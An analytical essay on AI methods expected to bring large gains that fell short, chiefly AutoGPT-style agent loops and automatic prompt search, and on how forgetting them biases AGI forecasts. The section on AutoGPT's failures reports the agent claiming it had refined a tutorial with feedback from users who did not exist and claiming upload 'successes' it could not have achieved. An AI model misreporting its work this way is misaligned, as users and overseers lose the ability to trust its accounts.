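# AI methods that were expected to bring large gains and fell short, and what forgetting them does to forecasts

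## The usual list of AI breakthroughs and how forecasters use it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, grew out of a series of inventions that histories of the field usually shorten to a handful of breakthroughs. These histories rarely mention other methods that people also expected to bring large gains. Four of these are the autonomous agent loops of 2023, in which a model sets itself tasks and works through them; software that searches for better-worded instructions; document lookup, intended to stop models from making false statements; and inputs so long that a model would need no other memory. Leaving them out may affect forecasts, because some people use the dates of earlier breakthroughs to estimate when the next one will come.

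The blogger Scott Alexander makes such an estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay of May 2026. He names six landmarks on the way to today's models:

- 1950s: neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, which learn by changing the strength of the connections.
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a neural network with further layers of units between input and output.
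- 2010: modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers on large collections of data.
- 2017: the transformer, a network design in which each word of a passage can draw on the other words around it, and with it the large language model.
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned language models into chatbots by training them towards answers that people prefer.
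- 2024: chain of thought and test-time compute, meaning that a model writes out intermediate steps and spends more computing on a question before it answers.

Alexander is responding to some critics who hold that language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They say AGI needs a "new paradigm" and is therefore too far off to worry about. Alexander disputes that inference. He treats the six landmarks as an evolutionary tree and asks how far back AGI and present models would share an ancestor. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, though not language models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. On either view, the missing idea is about as big as the transformer or deep learning. Alexander then uses the years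 since those two advances to estimate the wait for another, and arrives at a 25 percent chance of one within three to five years.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told an earlier version of this story in June 2024. His *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, splits progress into three streams: more computing power for training, more efficient training algorithms, and "unhobbling", which means simple changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He gives the example of a person who must answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. The same person does far better with a scratchpad, though their underlying ability hasn't changed.

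Aschenbrenner's unhobblings are human feedback, chain of thought, tools such as a web browser, better training after the main run, scaffolds and longer context windows. A scaffold is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and passes results back to it. He reported that on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2 percent of the tasks by itself and 14 to 23 percent inside the scaffold of a coding agent called Devin. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. He noted that it had grown from about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and called this "a huge deal". He expected further unhobbling to produce something like a remote co-worker by the end of 2027, but said it might fall short of that and produce "merely expert chatbots".

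Alexander's six landmarks, two years later, include neither scaffolds nor long context. That proves little by itself, since a list of six entries for seventy years is bound to be coarse, but the entries also depend a good deal on who draws up the list. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, a 2025 essay by Jack Morris, lists four breakthroughs: deep networks, transformers, human feedback and reasoning. Morris ties each to a new source of data (labelled images, the text of the web, human judgements, automatic checkers) and guesses that a fifth will come from video or robots. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, instead names a focus for each year. For 2023 he chooses LoRA, a cheap way of retraining a model for a particular use, which neither Alexander nor Morris mentions. The date given for the newest entry, reasoning, also varies. Alexander and Morris put it in 2024, when OpenAI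 released its first reasoning model, o1. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI quoted by Willison (2025), says that training on automatically checkable problems became a "new major stage" of the recipe in 2025.

Similar lists also support quite different forecasts. In Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a transcript of an April 2025 interview with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a speaker counts a few big "unlocks" over ten years, about one every three years, and asks how many more are needed to reach AGI. These unlocks are abilities (playing complex games, handling language, abstract reasoning) rather than methods. The interviewer, Patel, says Erdil expects AGI later than most people in San Francisco who think about it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Big Technology in January 2026 that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". His candidates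 included continual learning, better memory, and longer or more efficient context windows, although Aschenbrenner had already counted long context as a gain in 2024.

### Where a new method enters

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer has the model predict each next token in an enormous amount of text and shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. The weights normally stay fixed after training. When a user sends the model some text, called the prompt, the model continues it one token at a time.

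An *addition* here means a method added to the existing recipe for building or running AI models that is meant to make them more capable. Developers make some additions during training, which changes the model's weights. With human feedback, for example, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Other additions to training include cleaner data and examples of how to use a calculator or a search engine.

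A user can change how a model responds without changing its weights by putting a few solved examples before the question or asking the model to think step by step. Amii's *The small discoveries that unleashed the power of LLMs* explains that this lets the user direct a model to a new task immediately, without a specially trained copy, but leaves few ways to improve the result apart from changing the prompt or getting a bigger model.

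A scaffold changes what happens between calls to the model, and also leaves the weights as they are. A simple one might prompt the model for a plan, call it again for each step, run whatever code it writes, and paste the error messages into the next prompt. Developers can also have the model attempt the same question many times, then submit either the most common answer or the one rated highest by a verifier, a separate model trained to rate the attempts.

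A developer pays for extra training once, whereas longer prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts add to the cost of every use.

### Compute-equivalent gain

One method may add ten points on a mathematics test and another may cut the errors on a quiz by a third, and nobody can compare those figures directly. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such improvements into a single unit, training compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Their *compute-equivalent gain* is the number of times more training compute that would have raised performance as much as the method did. The calculation has four steps:

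1. Measure the performance *p* of a model with training compute *C* and without the method.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model with the same compute *C* and with the method.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the method would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide: the gain is *C′/C*.

Suppose a plain model scores 60 on some test and 67 with the method, and that plain models gain 10 points on this test for every tenfold increase in training compute. The seven-point improvement then corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(7/10), or about 5. If a tenfold increase in compute brought only 2 points, the same improvement would correspond to a gain of 10^(7/2), or about 3,200, even though the method is no better. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a very high figure can just mean that extra compute does little for that test.

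The measured gain can also depend on the direction of the comparison. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains a gain of 2 as reaching the same result with half the compute, which measures how much compute the method saves in matching the plain model's performance. Davidson and colleagues measure how much more compute the plain model would need to match the improved performance. The two figures agree only if the method helps small and large models equally.

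A method's gain also depends on the test. Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 20. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator, so the gain there was about 1.

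Reasoning models, the newest entry on Alexander's list, are a useful reference for the size of an acknowledged success. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares them with their likely predecessors. It finds gains of around tenfold on mathematics and science tests, with individual estimates ranging from a factor of 1 to 100. Epoch AI considers this plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on those tests. Reasoning brought essentially no gain on about a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models.

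The measure leaves out how much computing the method takes to run. LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions, let GPT-3.5 beat a plainly prompted GPT-4 on a programming test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 had about ten times the training compute, so the gain exceeds 10. But LATS searched up to eight steps deep, with five candidates per step and two model calls per candidate, or roughly 80 times the computing per problem. Anyone deciding whether to use LATS would want to know how well GPT-3.5 could do with 80 plain attempts and a sensible way to pick among them. Reasoning models raise the same difficulty because part of their advantage comes from writing longer answers. One model in the Epoch AI comparison wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking switched on.

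### Counting what is missing

All of these lists contain only successes, though the people who wrote them know that failures exist. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that if scaling ever stalls, the leading labs will go through the proposals for new paradigms "that they already have lying around" and try them until one breaks through, which he expects to take a few months. The actual time must depend partly on how many of the proposals work, and that number cannot be estimated from six dates of successes. Aschenbrenner mentions "many failed projects" in Situational Awareness but, like Alexander, does not count them. He says that some version of the obvious idea eventually works.

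Forecasters who rely on lists of AI breakthroughs risk survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its successes because the failures have been forgotten. We therefore need to know which methods the lists omit and whether a forecaster who remembered them would make a different forecast.

A list of failures can mislead as badly as a list of successes, because researchers propose far more methods than anyone could follow, most of them with modest hopes, and a sceptic could fill pages with the ones that went nowhere. So each case first needs a dated expectation. A method was *heralded* if identifiable people said at the time, in statements that can be dated, that it was about to bring a large gain. Aschenbrenner's hope that very long context might "onboard" a model, much as a company does a new employee, has a name and a date. But its horizon is the end of 2027, so nobody can fairly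 count it as a miss in 2026, whatever long context has achieved so far.

The next requirement is to compare the method with a plain alternative of similar cost. Depending on the method, the alternative might be the same model given a short, sensible prompt or several attempts at the question, or simpler software that does the same job. The costs should be similar because losing to a much more expensive alternative, or beating a much cheaper one, would prove little. A method *fell short* if it did not bring the promised gain in such a comparison by a stated date.

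Finally, a measurement from 2023 or 2024 is not enough to establish the method's standing in late 2026. Some methods fall out of use, some survive in a smaller role, and some start to work once the underlying models improve. In the last case, it takes some care to tell how much of the later success is due to the original idea.

A method that falls short of expectations may still be well worth using. For example, its promoters may have expected it to be worth a tenfold increase in training compute, when it turns out to be worth a twofold increase. A method has failed, at least for the task and date in question, if it does no better than the plain alternative. Someone who scores both kinds of method as zero will make the research of these years look less productive than it was, an error at least as large as the usual list's error of making it look more productive.

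## Autonomous agent loops: AutoGPT and BabyAGI

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are scaffolds, small programs that call a language model repeatedly so that it can work through a job without a person writing every prompt. Both appeared in the last days of March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT because he wanted a model that could pursue long-term goals without constant human help. BabyAGI came from Yohei Nakajima, who told Fortune (2023) that he was mainly an investor and new to GitHub. He started with the idea of an autonomous startup founder, and saw that the program would work better as a tool for general tasks only after he had tweeted about his prototype and a friend had named it BabyAGI.

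### Expectations in spring 2023

AutoGPT had 100,000 stars on GitHub by 21 April 2023, about three weeks after its release. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, so the figure is a better measure of curiosity than of use.

That April, Fast Company Middle East described such agents as an important step towards AGI. Its reporter acknowledged that BabyAGI was not generally intelligent, but thought its design could push language models in that direction. Nakajima suggested imagining two copies of ChatGPT, one creating tasks and the other doing them, which "would just continue to do work after you press Go". New Atlas' *The insane promise* predicted a one-click version before long, and that people would end up telling their phones to book a trip and leaving an agent to arrange it. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital found the demonstrations could be astounding, though the programs behind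 them were fairly simple. Investors put $12 million into Significant Gravitas that October.

As early as 14 April, *Hype grows over “autonomous” AI agents that loop GPT-4 outputs* (2023) reported that the two programs did not do very much yet and needed a lot of human help. Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware tried both and wrote on 22 April that he could not find a single practical use that they did well. He still thought the concept was solid and expected the programs to become more useful "very quickly".

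Promoters promised a lot from the loops, but hardly any of them gave a deadline more exact than "before long" or "very quickly." Measurements from late 2023 and 2024 still seem a fair test of those promises, since the promoters were talking about programs that people could already download, running on a model that already existed.

### One turn of the loop

In his most successful session, Piltch asked AutoGPT to build a website for a web design company he had made up. The session shows roughly how the loop works.

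1. **Goal.** The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Piltch asked for a home page, a contact page and a privacy policy stating that the company does not collect or sell user data. He also told it to stop when it had finished.
2. **Task list.** The program puts the goals into a prompt, and the model breaks them into smaller tasks.
3. **Choice of action.** The model writes out some reasoning and a plan, then names a command from a list in the prompt, such as a web search. In Piltch's session it proposed starting with the home page and looking at competitors' sites for ideas.
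4. **Tool call.** Ordinary code carries out the command. AutoGPT normally waits for the user to approve each one, but Piltch could approve the next 100 in advance.
5. **Stored result.** The program saves the outcome, so that it can include it in later prompts.
6. **Self-criticism.** The model's next output includes comments on its own work. One of these was a reminder that the privacy policy had to be "absolutely accurate".
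7. **Next task.** The model chooses another action, and the cycle repeats until the model issues a command to finish or the user interrupts it.

IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* describes the work as passing between a "task creation agent" and a "task prioritization agent". Both are calls to a language model, with different instructions for each. Sequoia Capital describes the design more plainly, as a light layer of prompting on a recursive loop, with persistent memory and the ability to write and run code.

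BabyAGI is simpler still. Its documentation, as quoted in Finxter's *AutoGPT vs BabyAGI*, describes a script that creates new tasks from an overall objective and the results of earlier tasks. Nakajima's first version did not carry out any actions, according to Fortune. If the task was to research healthy meals, the result was whatever the model wrote about them. Other developers later added versions that could act.

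Both programs could keep their memory in a vector database, which stores each result with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each new task, the program computes an embedding and fetches the stored results whose embeddings are closest to it. Sequoia Capital thought an ordinary text file would work just as well for most purposes.

### Where it broke

After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, Piltch had his three web pages. Under the privacy policy, the company might collect personal information, including names, addresses and browsing behaviour, though he had asked for the opposite. The home page described a team of experienced developers that did not exist. A human designer would have asked questions, as Piltch pointed out, but AutoGPT could only request permission to take its next step.

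The self-criticism didn't catch these mistakes, and it sometimes produced new ones. In another session, Piltch asked for a Windows tutorial. The model wrote a draft, proposed testing it on a group of users, and about ten seconds later reported that it had refined the text based on their feedback, although there were no users. During the website job, it also proposed uploading the files to a server. AutoGPT had no login details and, as far as Piltch knew, no means of uploading anything, yet the next output referred to its "successes" with the transfer. Once such a false statement is in the stored history, later prompts can present it to the model as fact.

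BabyAGI had more trouble getting past its first task. Piltch asked it for five Windows tutorials. It listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial, then kept replacing the whole list and starting again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It would have continued until he stopped it or his OpenAI credit ran out.

Lost context probably explains much of this repetition. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens, so if every step adds 500 tokens of reasoning and results, the history fills the window after 16 steps, and the program then has to leave something out. Karpathy blamed the limited context window for AutoGPT's tendency to "go off the rails". Fetching old results from a database helps only if the search finds the right ones, and a passage that resembles the current task may not be the one recording that the task is finished.

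Each of these detours cost money. OpenAI charged 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens for the cheapest version of GPT-4. A step with 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore cost 21 cents, and fifty such steps cost $10.50, whether or not the agent finished the job. GPT-3.5 was much cheaper but made more mistakes.

### How errors compound

Suppose a job takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing the job is then *p^n*. For 20 steps, that is 36 percent if each step is 95 percent reliable, and 82 percent if each is 99 percent reliable.

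The same formula gives the length of job that an agent completes half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. This is about 14 steps when *p* is 95 percent and 69 steps when it is 99 percent. Cutting the error rate to a fifth makes this length about five times greater, so a model that scores only slightly better on single questions may be a much better agent.

But this model assumes that nobody fixes mistakes. Suppose instead that the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any damage. The chance that a given step leaves an unrepaired error is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). If steps are 95 percent reliable and the agent repairs four errors out of five, only 1 percent of steps leave an error, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises to 82 percent. Good recovery can therefore help an agent as much as cutting its error rate to a fifth.

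Recovery takes extra steps and can't undo an email already sent. It also depends on evidence that something went wrong. An error message from a crashed program provides such evidence because it comes from outside the model. AutoGPT's criticism usually came from the same model that had made the mistake, looking at much the same text, so the low *r* is not surprising.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If no step fails in half of all jobs, and each step succeeds 90 percent of the time in the other half, average reliability per step is still 95 percent. But the agent finishes 56 percent of 20-step jobs, compared with 36 percent if every job were equally risky. When failures cluster in certain jobs, *p^n* underestimates the average completion rate and overestimates the rate for hard jobs.

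### GAIA

The best early measurement of AutoGPT comes from *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, November 2023). GAIA is a test of 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but tedious to answer. One asks for the number of patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, as listed on a US government website. Each question has a single short answer that a program can check and that should not appear in plain text on the web. Level 1 questions need at most about five steps. Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions can need any number of steps and tools.

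People got 92 percent right overall, and GPT-4 with plugins got 15 percent. The plugins were add-ons for tasks such as browsing and reading files, and the researchers chose them by hand for each question. AutoGPT also used GPT-4 but selected its tools automatically.

| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |
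| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.24 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

AutoGPT did better than plain GPT-4 at Level 1, worse at Level 2, and equally badly at Level 3. Mialon and colleagues call its Level 1 result disappointing next to plain GPT-4, which does not match their own figures. The percentages work out to about 22 correct answers out of 466 for AutoGPT and about 20 for plain GPT-4. AutoGPT had access to the web, which plain GPT-4 lacked, and took 40 times as long on Level 1 questions. It was also slower than the people were. GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model with no loop or tools, answered about 32 correctly.

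One of the GAIA researchers, Craig Swift, worked at AutoGPT, so this was hardly an attempt by competitors to make the program look bad. The comparison with plugins is less fair to AutoGPT, because a person had done part of the work by choosing the plugins. Mialon and colleagues also suspected that AutoGPT's prompts or settings might be at fault and called for a new evaluation. Still, AutoGPT was promoted as able to manage many steps by itself, and it answered about one of the 245 questions that needed five to ten steps. The version people were downloading in 2023, with the model of the time, fell short and came close to failing this test outright.

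### Elaborate agents against plain retrying

AutoGPT began as a hobby project, while researchers were building more careful loops. In Reflexion, a model that fails a task writes a short note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. LATS is a scaffold that uses tree search, but it was still unclear how well plain attempts without it would do for the same money.

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues measured both the cost and the accuracy of agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They compared these agents with some very simple strategies. One ran the model's program on the example tests supplied with the problem and, if it failed, asked the model again, up to five times. Another did the same but raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more varied, with each new attempt. A third started with a cheap model and moved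 to a more expensive one only after a failure.

The elaborate agents were not significantly more accurate than a simple strategy of retrying with a rising temperature. Reflexion cost over 50 percent more than that strategy, and LATS over 50 times more. At least on this test, much of the benefit people had credited to reflection and search seems to have come from having several tries and a way to tell when one had worked.

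That last condition matters because retrying is a sensible alternative only where something can check the answer. Programming problems with example tests are ideal for this, but a model answering a GAIA question has no similar check. HumanEval problems are also short, so the study is strong evidence against paying for Reflexion or LATS to write small functions, but much weaker evidence about jobs that take hours, in which an agent must remember what it has already tried.

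### Agents that could finish

By 2025 agents were doing useful work, especially in programming, mainly because training had changed. GPT-4 had learned mostly from text written by people and from human ratings of its answers, so it had little practice continuing a task after making a mistake. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on whole tasks. They give the model tools and a problem, let it take many steps, and have a program check the outcome, for instance by running tests on the finished code. Training then makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. The model makes mistakes during these attempts, and an attempt that recovers from a mistake earns the same reward as one without mistakes. This training can raise both *p* and *r* in the formula above.

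Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics. Over the same period, context windows also grew, so an agent could use more of its history, and developers gave models better tools for editing files, running code and browsing. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on browsing and reasoning tasks, averaged 67 percent on GAIA in February 2025, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins fifteen months earlier.

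The most widely quoted measure of agents' progress is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. METR has skilled people do most of the tasks and times them. It then runs each agent several times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

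*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *b* is how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the 50 percent horizon. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent runs for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours near the top of her range. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty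 and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months.

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 600-fold since GPT-4. Under the simple compounding model, with the number of steps proportional to human time, the error rate per step would have had to fall 600-fold. It seems more likely that agents got much better at noticing and repairing their errors. This fits METR's description of a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. In METR's results, failures also clustered on particular tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

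### How much the horizons can bear

The individual time horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but its human times are mostly estimates.

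Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth since GPT-4 may therefore look more impressive than it was, and the growth since 2025 may look less impressive than it was.

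A larger doubt concerns work that a program can't check. METR's November update included a task in which models had to design a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers, and the staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 have since reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. There are too few tasks of this kind to calculate a reliable doubling time for judgment.

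Ordinary work inside AI companies also looks harder than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, all at an 80 percent success rate. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google, which implies extrapolated horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours.

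Part of this gap is to be expected, given METR's own cautions. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear success criteria, and its human times come from people new to the project. Someone who already knows the code may need far less time for the same job, which shortens the measured horizon even if the agent does equally well. METR has also found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. But a factor of 33 is large, and it is a reason not to read "a working week" as a statement about ordinary office work. For comparison, GPT-4's 80 percent horizon on METR's tidier tasks was 37 seconds.

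The promise of 2023 has partly come true. A programmer can now give an agent a long, well-specified job with good tests and get back a finished result. Someone with a vague job that calls for taste is closer to the position Piltch was in, though with a far better assistant.

### The loop's share of the gain

The basic loop is still in use. METR evaluates every model inside a scaffold, and these scaffolds range from ReAct, a simple cycle of reasoning, acting and reading the result, to the commercial coding programs Claude Code and Codex. AutoGPT did not invent the loop, since ReAct dates from 2022 and Sequoia Capital already treated it as existing research when AutoGPT became popular.

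Loops differed greatly in how much they helped the same model. AutoGPT's loop helped GPT-4 answer about two more of the 466 questions on GAIA. Devin, the coding agent that Aschenbrenner cited, raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench at least sevenfold. Even in 2024, a loop was evidently worth having if it had good tools and a suitable task.

Changing the model did more. GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes was also measured in a scaffold, so most of the increase from there to a working week must come from something other than the presence of a loop. Better models can't explain all of that increase, because scaffolds have improved since and METR chooses one to suit each model. There is a small piece of evidence that the surrounding software matters less than the model. When METR (2026) changed its evaluation infrastructure that January, the change explained only a relatively small share of the shift in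 its estimates.

Credit can't be divided exactly between the loop and the model, because each makes the other more valuable. AutoGPT's loop appears to add almost nothing to GPT-4, but a loop appears to add a great deal to a 2026 model that has no tools, since that model can't otherwise open a web page or run a test. The loop's share of the credit therefore depends on whether it is added before or after the better model. The two are also harder to separate now that developers train models inside such loops, because a model may plan and correct itself without a scaffold that tells it to.

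For someone forecasting in April 2023, though, the order was not arbitrary, because GPT-4 already existed and the loop was new. The forecaster had to estimate how much the loop would add to GPT-4. In AutoGPT, it added very little. How to count the later success depends on whether one is judging the idea of the loop or the AutoGPT program. Piltch came close to the right forecast when he wrote that agents would improve if the language models did.

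## Automatic search for better prompts

Like AutoGPT, automatic prompt optimisation leaves a model's weights unchanged. A program tries many wordings of a prompt, scores each one and keeps the best.

### Why wording mattered

A language model that has just finished its main training run has been trained only to continue text. Given a maths problem, it may write a solution, or it may write another problem, because worksheets list problems one after another. The words around the problem affect which continuation is more likely, often in ways nobody can predict.

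In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how a prompt's wording affected the accuracy of PaLM 2-L, a Google model not trained to follow instructions, on a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. The model got 71.8 percent right when its answer began with "Let's think step by step", and 60.5 percent when it began with "Let's solve the problem together". It got 49.4 percent right when its answer began with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two.

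The phrase "Let's think step by step" comes from chain-of-thought prompting, a major success of the same period. Adding the phrase to prompts raised the GSM8K score of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. If people could gain thirty points with a five-word phrase, a program that tried hundreds of phrases might gain more.

In November 2022, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues expressed the hope in the title of their paper, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues set out the boldest expectation in *Promptbreeder* in September 2023. They saw prompt search as a way for a model to improve itself without changing its weights, and thought it would "likely continue to scale with ever larger and more capable LLMs". They gave no deadline, but three years and several generations of models seem enough for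 a first judgment.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) had already given some reason for caution. It tested how well GPT-3 and smaller models completed factual statements, using about a dozen wordings for each kind of fact. Earlier researchers had used many labelled examples to choose their prompts. With only five examples, the chosen wording scored 5 to 7 points below the best one and only slightly above a random pick. About a quarter of the time, it scored around 13 points below the average prompt.

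### How the search works

Most of these programs follow some version of the same procedure:

1. **Collect** questions with known answers, and set some of them aside for a final test.
2. **Propose.** Show a language model a few of the examples and ask what instruction would lead to those answers. Repeat this to get a pool of candidates.
3. **Score.** Run the target model with each candidate on a sample of questions and record the share it gets right.
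4. **Select** the candidates with the highest scores.
5. **Vary.** Ask a model to reword or improve them.
6. **Repeat** steps 3 to 5 until the scores stop rising or the money runs out.
7. **Test** the winner once on the questions set aside at the start.

Let *f*(*ρ*, *Q*, *A*) be 1 if the model, given instruction *ρ* and question *Q*, returns the right answer *A*, and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find the *ρ* with the highest expected value of *f* over all questions of that kind. But the program can only calculate the average of *f* over its sample, which can differ a good deal from the expected value.

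APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), the program by Zhou and colleagues, mostly skips steps 5 and 6. It generates 50 candidates by default and does most of its scoring on those that do well on the first few questions. Zhou and colleagues tried repeating the loop, but the best candidate hardly improved, so they switched repetition off by default.

OPRO, from Yang and colleagues, depends on repeated rounds of writing and scoring instructions. The program shows a model the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from worst to best, and requests one that would score higher. It does this eight times per step, for up to 200 steps. In one comparison, none of 50 instructions written all at once was better than the starting phrase, which scored 60.8 percent on the test. Five steps of eight instructions led to "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3 percent.

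Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 prompts, sometimes with worked examples attached. It compares two at a time and replaces the worse with an altered copy of the better. The instructions for altering prompts also evolve, so Fernando and colleagues describe the system as improving how it improves. The best prompt it found for GSM8K was little more than the word "SOLUTION".

DSPy is a software framework for systems that call a model several times, for instance to write a search query, read the results and then answer. A programmer describes the steps, and DSPy works out the prompts. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of such systems, cites DSPy as a framework that searches for good worked examples to include in a prompt. A later DSPy optimiser, MIPROv2, searches over instructions and examples together, using the scores of past combinations to choose which to try next.

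*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses more than the score to improve prompts. A model reads a record of what happened at each step, along with any feedback such as a compiler's error message, and rewrites the prompt for one step. GEPA keeps the new version if it does better on a small batch of questions. It picks the next prompt to revise at random from those that are the best on at least one validation question, favouring those that lead on many. On four tasks, this selection rule gave a gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always revised the prompt with the highest average.

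The table gives a main result for each. The DSPy figures come from *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026), which ran MIPROv2 with the same number of rollouts as GEPA. A rollout is one run of the system on one question.

| Program | Model and task | Baseline | Result | Size of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | InstructGPT, 24 short language tasks | 74.9% with human-written instructions | 81.0% | 50 candidates per task |
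| OPRO | PaLM 2-L, GSM8K | 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" | 80.2% | up to 1,600 candidates |
| Promptbreeder | PaLM 2-L, GSM8K | 60.5% with a prompt that asks for a plan first | 83.9% | 50 prompts, 20 to 30 generations |
| DSPy (MIPROv2) | GPT-4.1 mini, average of six tasks | 50.2% with simple prompts | 56.9% | 3,936 rollouts per task |
| GEPA | Qwen3 8B, average of six tasks | 45.2% with simple prompts | 54.9% | 3,936 rollouts per task |

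Promptbreeder's gain of 23 points was measured against a weak baseline. "Let's think step by step" had already scored 71.8 percent with the same model on the same test, so the gain over the best-known human-written prompt was 12 points.

### A ten-point gain from nothing

Suppose a program tests 50 prompts that are all equally good. With any of them, the model answers 70 percent of questions correctly in the long run. The program scores each prompt on 100 questions, much as Promptbreeder does. The standard deviation of a score is then

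√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. The highest of 50 independent scores lies, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and 70 + 2.25 × 4.6 is about 80. So the program finds a "winner" that seems ten points better than the rest, though there is nothing to choose between them.

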